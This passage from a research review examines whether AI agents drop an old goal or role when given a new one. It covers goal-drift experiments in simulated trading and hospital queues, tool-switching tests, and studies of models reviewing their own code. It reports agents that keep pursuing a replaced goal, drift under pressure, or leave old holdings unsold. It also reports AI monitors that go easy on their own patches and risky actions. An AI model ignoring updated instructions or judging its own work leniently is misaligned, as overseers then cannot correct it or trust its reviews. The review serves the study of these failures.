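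The three other models did badly. Qwen3-VL-235B went back to an eliminated rule about half the time. Some of the good scores also fell when the cards were shown as pictures instead of text, with Grok 4.1 Fast dropping from 0.825 to 0.077 on the harder version. Since these models could follow a change of rule in text, they more likely misread the cards than failed to switch rules.

### Tools that quietly stop working

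*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to tool use, which is closer to the work agents usually do. For 90 turns, a user asks an agent to find times for meetings. The agent has three groups of tools that can look up a free slot. The tools have different names but do the same thing, and only one group works at a time. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B takes over. Further changes can follow after turns 40 and 65. The agent gets no warning of a change, only a bare failure message when it calls a tool that doesn't work.

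The design includes a suitable baseline. After turn 40, Ye continued each run from the same saved point in three ways: group B kept working, group A came back, or group C worked for the first time. The table shows the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group over the next 25 turns, from 16 runs per model.

| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
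| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 74% | 23% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% | 25% |

All four models did worst when an unfamiliar group of tools became the only one that worked. MiMo did much better after a change back to A than with no change at all, because it had never really stopped using A. Its old habit counted as success once the tools changed back, which is a good reason to be suspicious of any test with only one kind of switch.

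The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek tended to settle on one group early and stay there. In one run it chose A at the start and called only A for the rest of the recorded stretch, even after the working group changed to B and then C. At turn 41 it noted "All failed" in its reasoning, took a meeting time from a time-zone comparison tool, and moved on to drafting the invitation. In another run, MiMo had been using both A and B. When only C worked, it more than doubled its calls to A and B and never tried C.

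GPT-5.5 usually found the working group but kept calling the others too. It followed one fixed routine in only 9% of the stretches after a change, compared with 50% for DeepSeek and 66% for both Gemini and MiMo. When group C started working after turn 40, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the requests, while DeepSeek completed 66%, MiMo 60% and Gemini 39%.

Ye's headline score, set-shifting accuracy, is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working tool group after each change. An agent that sends half its calls to that group after each of two changes scores 0.25, even if it completes every request. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14. Its average rose to 0.86 with a few added lines telling the agent to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded, to "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails", and not to mix groups in a single turn. The same lines raised DeepSeek from 0.38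 to 0.74, but Gemini only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo from 0.13 to 0.15.

Most of GPT-5.5's improvement probably came from the ban on mixing groups rather than from reduced inertia. It was already calling the working group on most turns and mainly needed to stop making the redundant calls. DeepSeek provides better evidence of reduced inertia, because without the instruction it often missed the working group altogether. On turns when the unfamiliar group was the working one, it failed to call that group 36% of the time without the instruction and never with it. For MiMo, the same failure rate rose from 34% to 44% with the instruction.

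Old habits can explain only some of these failures. Just before turn 40, DeepSeek had settled on group B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When the agents in these runs later missed group C, they nearly always went back to B, much like a person sticking with an old sorting rule. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so it mostly had no habit to abandon, and Ye attributes its failures to trouble forming a routine.

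Ye also checked whether the failure messages were too vague, by having them state that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Accuracy barely changed, going from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 on the sequence tested and from 0.36 to 0.34 for DeepSeek, though each model had only four or five runs with the clearer message. The agents changed their approach when told what to do about a failure, but not when given better information about it.

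### Noticing a change and obeying one

If a rule changes without notice and a model keeps following the old one, it has failed to infer the change and may still be acting on its best estimate of what the user wants. If the user announces the change and the model still follows the old rule, either it missed the instruction or something else outweighed it. Task-set inertia could explain both failures, but poor reasoning, weak exploration or misread evidence could also explain the first, and these causes are hard to tell apart in a test that hides the change.

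Skill at card sorting may have little to do with skill at visible task switching. Among the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on the harder text version of card sorting correlated at only 0.24 with scores on the visible task switches. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The result gives no reason to expect an agent that sorts cards well to drop its old job when asked.

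Role changes are usually announced. When a user tells a coding agent that it is now the reviewer and must leave the files alone, the agent doesn't have to discover this from failed tool calls, so its performance at card sorting wouldn't explain why it edited a file anyway. The visible switches between summaries and algebra are a closer comparison, as is GPT-4o mini's tendency to recognise a new topic while holding on to the old one, but neither is very close. The summaries were finished, so the model had nothing left to pursue, and a change of topic does not forbid anything. In the tool experiment, the agent's goal stayed the same and only the means of achieving it changed.

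The user may still leave some requirements of the new role unsaid, though, such as that passing tests is no longer enough or that the agent no longer has permission to edit. The agent has to infer these changes, as it would in a card-sorting test, but without the feedback that makes card sorting possible. In card sorting, a wrong match gets the reply "Incorrect", and a call to a tool that no longer works returns an error, but a reviewer that approves a bad patch by the old standard gets no error message.

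## Do agents drop an old goal when given a new one?

Most newer agents drop an old goal when a new one replaces it, but some do not, and a few adopt the new goal without undoing what they did for the old one. In the experiment closest to a role change, researchers replaced an agent's goal with its opposite after 15 rounds of work. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers did not tell the agents about the change, so these two models may not have detected it.

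### A fund with two incompatible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, built a simulated trading task to measure goal drift, which happens when an agent's actions move away from the goal in its instructions. The agent manages investments for a fictional fund, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter of a year, in which the agent receives money and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It can look up each company's emissions, buy and sell stocks, and view its portfolio. The fast-growing companies are heavy emitters and the clean ones barely grow, so the agent cannot pursue both goals at once.

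*Inherited Goal Drift* uses the same task with newer models and calculates drift from the state of the portfolio:

drift = 0.5 – 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal – money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget

An agent's drift score is 0 if all its money is in stocks that fit its goal and 1 if all of it is in stocks that conflict with the goal. An agent with 70 of every 100 dollars in stocks that fit and 30 in stocks that conflict has a drift of 0.5 – 0.5 × (0.7 – 0.3) = 0.3. Uninvested money counts half as much as money in conflicting stocks, so an agent that put 70 dollars in stocks that fit and left 30 uninvested would score 0.15.

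An agent can drift from its goal without having had a different one before, for example because it gives in to pressure. Drift is therefore evidence of carry-over only if the agent pursued another goal first and would have drifted less had it not.

### Pressure and inherited histories

*Inherited Goal Drift* first tested agents whose goal did not change. They had to maximise profit for 30 quarters while receiving emails and reports about the environmental harm their investments caused. The test was run ten times per model on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without reasoning before acting. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably, while drift in the others was zero or very close to it. The other models can evidently keep a goal under pressure, which is useful when the goal stays the same but might not be when it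 changes.

The researchers then took a single run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards green stocks for 30 quarters, and had the other models continue this prefilled history as their own for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini, which had both resisted the pressure when they started from scratch, kept buying green stocks and usually drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Sonnet tended to identify the profit goal correctly but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

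This looks like carry-over from the history, but the history included messages praising the new direction as well as GPT-4o-mini's decisions. The simulation starts sending these messages once an agent drifts. After taking over, Qwen3-235B wrote of the fund's "positive recognition" for its community standards. It may have concluded that its employer was pleased with the green strategy, which would be a poor reading of the system prompt rather than the persistence of an old task set. All the models also inherited the same run, so anything odd about that run would have affected every result.

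### A switch planned in advance

Both teams also tested agents that knew from the start that their goal would change. Arike and colleagues told agents to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion in assets, and then to minimise emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. The agents had to check for themselves whether the fund had reached the target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, including some with a first phase of 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens.

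Length alone explained little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less. The content of the earlier turns therefore mattered more than their number, perhaps because the agents were imitating them.

*Inherited Goal Drift* reversed the order of the goals. Agents minimised emissions for 16 or 32 quarters, until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, and then had ten quarters to maximise profit. Among the newer models, only Qwen3-235B and standard Sonnet drifted much after the 16-quarter phase. The reasoning version of Sonnet did too after the 32-quarter phase.

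Taking over from GPT-4o-mini was harder. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten quarters of the second, mostly without switching to the new goal, before another model took over for the last ten. Only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently reduced drift to zero after a 16-quarter first phase, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-quarter one.

In the planned switch, the original system prompt described both goals, so the agents always knew that the first was temporary. A coding agent does not usually know that it will later become a reviewer, which might make a role change harder than a planned switch. However, the agents in the planned switch had to work out when to change goals, which an agent does not have to do when a user announces its new role.

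### Replacing the goal with its opposite

In the goal reversal test, each model spent 15 quarters maximising profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimising emissions, and the model continued for ten more quarters. They counted an agent as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal over those ten quarters was above 0.8. The exact threshold made little difference, because agents almost always pursued one goal or the other completely.

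Qwen3-235B and standard Sonnet consistently kept maximising profit after the goal changed. In one run, Sonnet then ranked the available stocks by growth, rated the oil companies BP and EOG "excellent", and planned to spend its whole quarterly budget on them. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately. The reasoning version of Sonnet also usually switched, so reasoning made a large difference for Sonnet, although standard Gemini switched without it.

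The reasoning version of Sonnet, however, took its earlier profit-seeking for a mistake. It had followed its instructions for 15 quarters, but the edit had removed the old instruction from the context, so the agent saw a long record of profit-seeking under a prompt that asked for low emissions. "OH NO!" it wrote in one run. "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It then resolved to sell all its high-emission stocks.

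In goal reversal, the new instruction sits at the beginning of the context, before 15 quarters of contrary behaviour, and nothing marks it as new, whereas the instruction to review in the bug-fix example comes last. An agent that rereads its system prompt carefully will find the new goal, but one that mainly continues from its latest turns may miss it. The researchers couldn't tell whether Qwen3-235B and Sonnet had missed the edit or had seen it and chosen to carry on. An ordinary role change, announced by a user, should be harder to miss, but it would leave the old goal in the context, so it is unclear whether these models would handle it better or worse.

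The pressure on the agents also changed direction at the switch. During the first 15 quarters they received messages opposing the fund's pursuit of profit, and afterwards they received messages opposing its concern for emissions. An agent that kept seeking profit was both continuing its old behaviour and giving in to the newest messages. The first test can't separate these effects, because it applied pressure only against the profit goal. A further group of agents that minimised emissions for all 25 quarters, and received the same pro-profit messages in the last ten, would help separate them. If Qwen3-235B kept minimising emissions in that group, its earlier work on profit would probably be the cause of its failure. Arike and colleagues found that older models gave in less to pressure for profit than to pressure for lower emissions, which slightly supports that explanation.

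One reason for this test is that models may recognise and favour their own output, but the test cannot show that they do. Testing for that would mean putting the same model through the same reversal after another model's history, presented as someone else's. If the model kept the old goal only after its own work, it would be showing favouritism, but if it kept the goal in both cases, it would be a better candidate for task-set inertia.

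### Stocks that the agents did not sell

Several agents that had to switch goals did only part of what the new goal required. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini in the 32-quarter test, most models named the profit goal correctly and put each new budget into fast-growing stocks, but they did not sell the green stocks already in the portfolio.

The formula counts the whole portfolio, so an agent can get a high drift score for keeping old stocks even if all its new decisions are correct. Suppose an agent inherits 26 quarters of green investments worth $10 million each, then invests $10 million correctly in each of the next ten quarters and sells nothing. If prices stay the same, it ends with $260 million in the wrong stocks and $100 million in the right ones, a drift of 0.72. If it inherits 42 quarters of green investments, its drift is 0.81. Models scored worse after the longer history. The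 researchers suggest that a longer context may increase drift, but having more unsold stocks would also have worsened the score.

The old goal does not explain well why agents keep their green stocks, because an agent still trying to reduce emissions should have spent its new money on green stocks too. In one planned switch, Qwen3-235B wrote that environmental considerations were "Not my responsibility" and described two green stocks as "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", a stated reason that concerns permission rather than emissions.

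Unclear instructions may have caused some of the drift. The system prompt tells agents to use 100% of their quarterly budget for the current goal, which could mean only the new money. A later line adds that the budget includes "previous investments that can be sold if no longer optimal". The researchers regard this as explicit, and mostly it is, but "can be sold" also sounds a little like an option. They tested the line's effect by running the takeover with and without it. With the line, GPT-5-mini did much better and followed the profit goal perfectly. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and standard Gemini drifted marginally more. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of GPT-5-mini's drift when the line was missing, but not much of the other models' drift.

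Agents that had spent longer on an old goal left stocks unsold even when the instruction to sell was quite clear. In the second phase of their experiment, Arike and colleagues told agents to "sell all stocks in your portfolio that generate comparatively high emissions." Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost nothing that conflicted with this new goal, but the longer it had spent pursuing profit, the more of its old stocks it failed to sell. Across all the models that drifted, failing to sell was a larger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

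The remaining possibility is that the agents gave up the old goal but didn't finish selling what they had bought for it. Each quarter, an agent receives new money and a list of things to buy, which prompts it to buy, but nothing similar prompts it to review old purchases. To sell, it has to inspect its portfolio, decide which holdings no longer fit, and issue a separate order for each. Because it mostly needed to buy during the first phase, it might keep buying every quarter out of routine, even after dropping the goal that the routine served. It would then be carrying over a way of working rather than a goal.

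The failure to sell might not be carry-over from the old goal at all. An agent that starts a fresh session with a portfolio full of green stocks and an instruction to maximise profit might also neglect to sell them. Arike and colleagues' baseline agents started with no stocks, so they do not test this. The models can sell, since those that adopted the reversed goal ended with portfolios that fitted it.

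For a coding agent, the equivalent of unsold stocks is work left over from the old role, such as a half-finished edit or a test process that is still running. Leaving the stocks alone was an error in the trading task, but a coding agent asked for a review would often be right to leave its earlier work alone, since the user probably doesn't want the patch undone. A reviewer that edits a file errs by acting when it shouldn't, and agents that fail to sell stocks provide little evidence about how common that is.

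### When the system and the user disagree

The researchers tested whether the agents that kept the old goal did so because they gave too little weight to their system prompt. They set profit as the goal in the system prompt, then immediately added a user message telling the agent to minimise emissions instead. The agent had done no earlier work and was under no pressure. They counted the runs in which average drift from the system prompt's goal stayed below 0.2 over ten quarters.

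GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in all ten runs. The table compares the newer models' results with those from the planned switch and the reversal.

| Model | Planned switch after 32 quarters | Goal reversal | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Low drift | Switched | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | Low drift | Switched | Rarely |
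| Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Notable drift | Usually switched | More often than standard Sonnet |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | Notable drift | Kept the old goal | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Notable drift | Kept the old goal | More often than any model except the two GPTs |

A model's tendency to favor the system prompt over user messages is a poor predictor of whether it will follow a new system prompt mid-task. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt when it conflicted with a user message, but ignored a new system prompt after 15 quarters of work. The Gemini models followed the new system prompt immediately, even though they readily let users override system prompts.

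Standard Sonnet ignored a silent edit to its system prompt, but when a user message contradicted the prompt, it wrote, "My goal has been changed", and followed the user. It may therefore change goals readily when told to. But each test included only one of two relevant factors, an explicit instruction to change or earlier work in the context. Both are present when an executor is told to become a reviewer, and these results don't show which would have more influence on the model's behavior.

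### A queue in an emergency room

The researchers built a second task to see whether the results depended on trading. In it, agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Their goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were, while messages about deaths and bad publicity urged them to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that the agent put in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is at the front and the other at the back, two of those pairs are wrong and the drift is 0.5.

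Inherited histories had less effect in the patient task than in the trading task. When models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably. When they took over after a planned switch, only Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini failed to recover completely. Without a takeover, though, after 30 steps of putting the sickest patients first, both Gemini versions and GPT-5-mini had more trouble returning to prioritizing by insurance status than they had returning to the profit goal in the trading task.

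The researchers think agents recover more easily in the queue task mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Another likely reason is that up to four patients leave the queue at each step, which removes part of the old ordering, whereas a green stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. If so, part of the drift in the trading task comes from the lasting results of old decisions rather than their influence on new ones.

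The difficulty with the planned switch is also hard to interpret. A model may be reluctant to use insurance as a reason to keep a critically ill patient waiting, whatever its earlier goal was. Each model ran this task only five times, so small differences between models mean little.

### Newer models and changing requests

The trading experiments ended in February 2026, and newer models have since replaced all those tested. The experiments also gave agents only two, directly opposed goals, and each model had at most ten runs. A reviewer's goal overlaps with an executor's, since both roles aim for a correct patch, so an agent could mix the two roles in ways it could not when choosing between profit and emissions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* uses realistic coding tasks, but it measures whether agents keep to a constraint, not whether they drop one that has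 been replaced.

Experiments on later models have mostly changed the user's request instead of the agent's overall goal. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents about 60% of the way through a task to correct the request. More than half of the agents running Claude Opus 4.5 met the corrected request within about 15 more actions. Agents that were not told of the correction almost never met the new request, so the successes came from following the correction. Most agents that adapted did so within about ten actions. Those that did not adapt may have kept pursuing the old request, or the task may have been too hard for them.

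*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a better control, in which the user interrupted the task without changing it. The conversations gave a task piece by piece, and some included a change to one requirement, such as reducing the number of bags in a purchase from four to two. Across eight models and 414 tasks, accuracy was 55.4% with no interruption, 51.0% when the user asked for two clarifications but changed nothing, and 49.9% when the user changed a requirement. So about four fifths of the loss would have occurred after any interruption, and only 1.1 percentage points were specific to the change.

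That small remainder varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 253 tasks without a change and 257 with one, while GPT-5.6 Luna solved 261 without a change and 247 with one. Average accuracy was lowest, at 47.4%, when the user proposed a change and then withdrew it. The original task remained the right one throughout, so these errors cannot come from models continuing an old task after it was replaced. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever a user has mentioned as still in force.

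Many changes lower performance more than one does. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which users replaced requirements up to five times and added constraints that they later dropped. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 59% of 125 tasks when it received the final version directly and 18% after the most tangled conversations. The other seven models fell by similar amounts. In a separate comparison, models averaged 0.47 in conversations with changes and 0.73 in conversations of the same length without them, so length is not the main cause. But the conversations without changes gave the whole task in the first message, so some of the difference may come from having to piece the task together from several messages.

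Reasoning models can do very well when each change is clear and the choice is simple. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave four of them purchasing and scheduling problems whose constraints the user had revised. Each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the rest were technical failures or unusable outputs. Models can do much worse when they have to track changes through a long record. After 2,048 operations in warehouse and software logs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both were right every time when given a summary of that state. This suggests that stating the new requirements in full would help when a user changes an agent's role after a long session.

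Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, compared changing a detail of a task with changing the whole task, which is closer to a role change. On school mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 99% when it received the problem in one message, 97% after two changes of detail and 87.5% after two changes of task. On database queries, the scores were 80%, 77% and 65%. On real coding problems, the drop was smaller, from 86% in one message to 82% after two changes of task, a difference of two problems out of 50. The older GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the same problems, but it often ran out of permitted tool calls, so its score is weak evidence of whether it was still pursuing an earlier task.

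Some of these errors occur because the agent doesn't recognise the new task. In the mathematics conversations, GPT 5.1 correctly described what the user currently wanted 89% of the time after one change of task and 82% after two. Restating the full request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below 80%.

The tasks also shared information, so an agent could fail by discarding too much from the old task. Tack and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to combine details from before a change of task with details from after it. A reviewer also has to combine old and new information. It must give up the aim of getting its patch accepted, but it still needs the customer's original complaint.

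## Do models judge their own work fairly when asked to review it?

Models tend to overrate their own work when it appears earlier in the conversation as something they wrote. For code, this bias mostly disappears if another model wrote the patch, which suggests that it comes from authorship rather than from having just acted as an executor. A fresh session hides that the work is the model's own, but the model can still repeat its mistakes. The most direct comparison found no clear benefit from using a fresh session.

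### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested for self-attribution bias in judgements of whether code was correct, using SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, each with tests that show whether a patch works. They chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. A model read the bug report and the relevant files, wrote a patch, and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale.

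The researchers collected this rating in three ways. In the baseline, a user's message in a fresh session presented the patch with no sign of who wrote it. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn version, the model wrote the patch in one message, and the user then asked it for a rating. This last version is the closest to a role change, although its history is a single patch rather than twenty turns of work.

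They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn version, where the patch was in its previous message, and 0.89 in the same-turn version, where it had just written the patch in the same reply. These scores mean it ranked about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, respectively. Most of the change came from failing patches, which GPT-5 rated higher when they appeared to be its own. Ratings of passing patches rose less.

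The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these numbers. One passage seems to attribute them all to Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the caption of the ratings figure, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. Claude scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared in its own earlier message. That result alone could mean that Claude is less prone to the bias than GPT-5. However, the researchers also had many models rate each other's patches, and ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own.

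A baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that only reads a patch. A reader commenting on *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, the researchers' summary of their work, noticed that most models scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how informative the ratings were. The differences between the three versions are probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

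Models also tended to judge their own insecure code and risky actions as less dangerous. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, had found the same. In tests that varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason when judging how harmful a patch was, longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### The author or the executor?

Two controls help identify the cause. In one, the researchers put insecure patches in a user's message and changed only the statement about who wrote them. Telling a model it was the author usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The researchers ran this control only on ratings of harmfulness, but it suggests that being told "you wrote this" is not enough to make a model lenient.

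The other control presented a different model's patch as the rater's own earlier message, and the bias mostly vanished for code. According to the paper's summary, models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards others' when the patches were in a user's message. The results for code were roughly as follows.

| Who wrote the patch | Patch in a user's message | Patch in the model's earlier message |
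|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Little leniency | Clear leniency |
| Another model | Little leniency | Usually little leniency |

A model apparently reviews a patch unfairly only when the patch appears among its own messages and the model also wrote it. Khullar and colleagues think models recognise their own answers, but did not establish how.

This pattern is evidence against task-set inertia. If a model kept its old goal of getting the patch accepted, it should be lenient towards any patch that the conversation shows it producing, including one that another model actually wrote. Models usually showed little leniency towards those patches.

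The argument is not conclusive. Writing one patch is a very short time to spend as an executor, and a task set might need many turns to build up. A model that does not recognise the patch may also not treat the history as its own work, so it would have no executor's role to carry over. A more direct test would have a model write a patch and then review a colleague's, but the researchers did not run one. Their results also varied outside code. In simulated computer tasks, models were sometimes more lenient towards actions in their own messages, even though they had not chosen those actions.

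The bias does not need a long history of steps leading up to the work. These tests had hardly any such steps, because the researchers gave the model the files it needed and the conversation did not preserve its reasoning. A long history might still add to the bias, but the researchers say they did not study realistic agent sessions with many turns.

### Errors that a model leaves in its own answer

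Tsui (2025) found in *Self-Correction Bench* that where an error appears strongly affects whether a model corrects it, even when the model did not make the error. Tsui put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. For example, a model corrected the sum when the user's message asked for 1 + 1 and gave the answer as 3, but when its own reply began with that answer, it stopped there.

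Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 – (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model ends with the right answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's messages but only 30% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 – 0.3/0.8, or 62.5%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 open models without step-by-step reasoning, across trivial questions, school mathematics and harder problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

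The models were often capable of correcting the error. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong statement reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning turned on, it recovered from 89.4% without the added word. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or none, and a few did better with errors in their own replies.

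These errors were planted, so the 64.5% does not estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes. When Tsui moved models' natural errors into a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These figures are only a lower bound on the share the models were able to correct, since a model may miss an error in a user's message that it is able to correct.

Position mattered a lot in Tsui's study, while another model's patch in the history had little effect on GPT-5-era judges. This may be because Tsui did not ask the models to review anything. A model partway through a reply tends to continue it, whereas a false statement from a user calls for a response. Tsui cannot separate the effect of the message type from that of the error's position, and so makes no claim about authorship.

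Training explains much of this. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain almost no answers that include an error followed by its correction. Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, most of which contained such corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. An agent that overlooks its own error may therefore never have learned to stop and correct itself, which is different from favouring its own work. Self-attribution bias is probably a separate problem, because it also affected reasoning models when the user explicitly asked them for a rating.

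### Preference and shared mistakes

Older research has tested whether models prefer their own text when choosing between alternatives. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries and found that the models could often recognise their own and tended to prefer them. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better or worse, the preference strengthened or weakened accordingly, which suggests that recognition causes the preference.

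Swapping the labels that named each summary's source reversed some models' preferences on some sets of texts. The stated author therefore mattered more than in Khullar and colleagues' test, perhaps because a label stands out more when a model chooses between two texts.

A model can fairly prefer its own work if that work is better. It may also seem to favour its work when it has simply misunderstood the task in the same way as both writer and reviewer. Khullar and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing ratings of the same patch when it appears in different places in the context.

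A model can seem to favour its own work when its errors are just hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions to hard mathematics problems. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, not on its own, so Gemini's errors may just have been harder to find. Both models and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, found errors more easily in Claude's solutions.

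A lenient self-review can also come from a model that is lenient with everyone. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents wrote research papers and scored each other's. Codex gave every agent its lowest scores and Kimi Code gave every agent its highest, with an average gap of 2.8 points between the two. Kimi Code did not score its own papers highest. The researchers concluded that a reviewer's overall severity mattered more than favouritism.

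### Does a fresh session help?

Agents often check their work in the conversation that produced it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined ten agents doing command-line tasks. They found when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point, and ran the official test on it.

The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs, but noticed only 61% of the wrong ones. When they reported an error, there was one 93% of the time. When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The 52% figure is low partly because the tasks were difficult. Together, the rates imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right. The agents were still working as executors when they checked, and without a comparison with reviews done in a fresh session, nobody can tell how many errors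 they missed because the work was their own.

Song made that comparison in the experiment with planted errors described earlier. The full results give separate figures for the two parts of the F1 score, precision (the share of reported defects that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found).

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with the work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
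| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The reviewer in the same session does not look lenient. It reported an average of 5.6 defects per item, compared with 4.5 for a reviewer in a fresh session, and found slightly more of the planted errors. However, it was less precise, as a larger share of its reports were wrong or concerned something Song had not planted.

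Song originally reported a significant advantage for the fresh session, based on only the first of three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the others. While re-examining the records, Song also found that 92% of the descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions might not have been the model's own output. The difference between the fresh session and a single same-session review is not significant without the excluded run (p = 0.26) but would have been with it (p = 0.043), so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

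The second same-session review did significantly worse than the fresh session (p = 0.004). Song infers that a second look helps only in a fresh session. However, the prompt for the second review asked the model to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. The similar number of reported defects suggests that Song scored that review on its own. If so, a model that followed the instruction would have lost credit for errors it had already found, and the low score may come from the prompt rather than the session.

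The experiment has other weaknesses. The work was in Korean, and the scoring program compared reviewers' words with Korean descriptions, but reviewers in fresh sessions often wrote in English. The program could also credit a report that named the right line but the wrong problem. Most importantly, Song had the errors planted in separate sessions, so the same-session reviewer had not made them. The experiment can test whether the conversation distracts or anchors a reviewer, but it provides little evidence about whether models are lenient towards their own mistakes.

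Even a clear benefit from a fresh session would not prove that the original session was biased. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists other reasons a second session with the same model might find more problems: it can concentrate on checking finished work, look up evidence for a particular claim, or compare several attempts that disagree.

Developers can give a fresh reviewer selected information without the whole conversation. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a tool at GA technologies that starts three types of reviewer from inside a developer's coding agent. None receives the earlier conversation. One type works from the code alone, another can consult outside sources, and a third reads the company's own review rules. This setup recovers some of the knowledge lost by starting a fresh session.

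### Mistakes that survive a fresh session

A model can be unusually likely to accept its own errors even when nothing in its context identifies them as its own. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session that didn't show which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

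Models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, where 1 would mean no difference. If a model accepted 60% of other models' errors, a ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted about 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean about 93%.

Repeated misunderstanding is a better explanation than favouritism. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their original answers, they made the same or a compatible mistake in 79% of the cases they had got wrong. A fresh session cannot prevent this, because the model misreads the image the same way each time, as the agent in the clock-change example might misread the customer's complaint.

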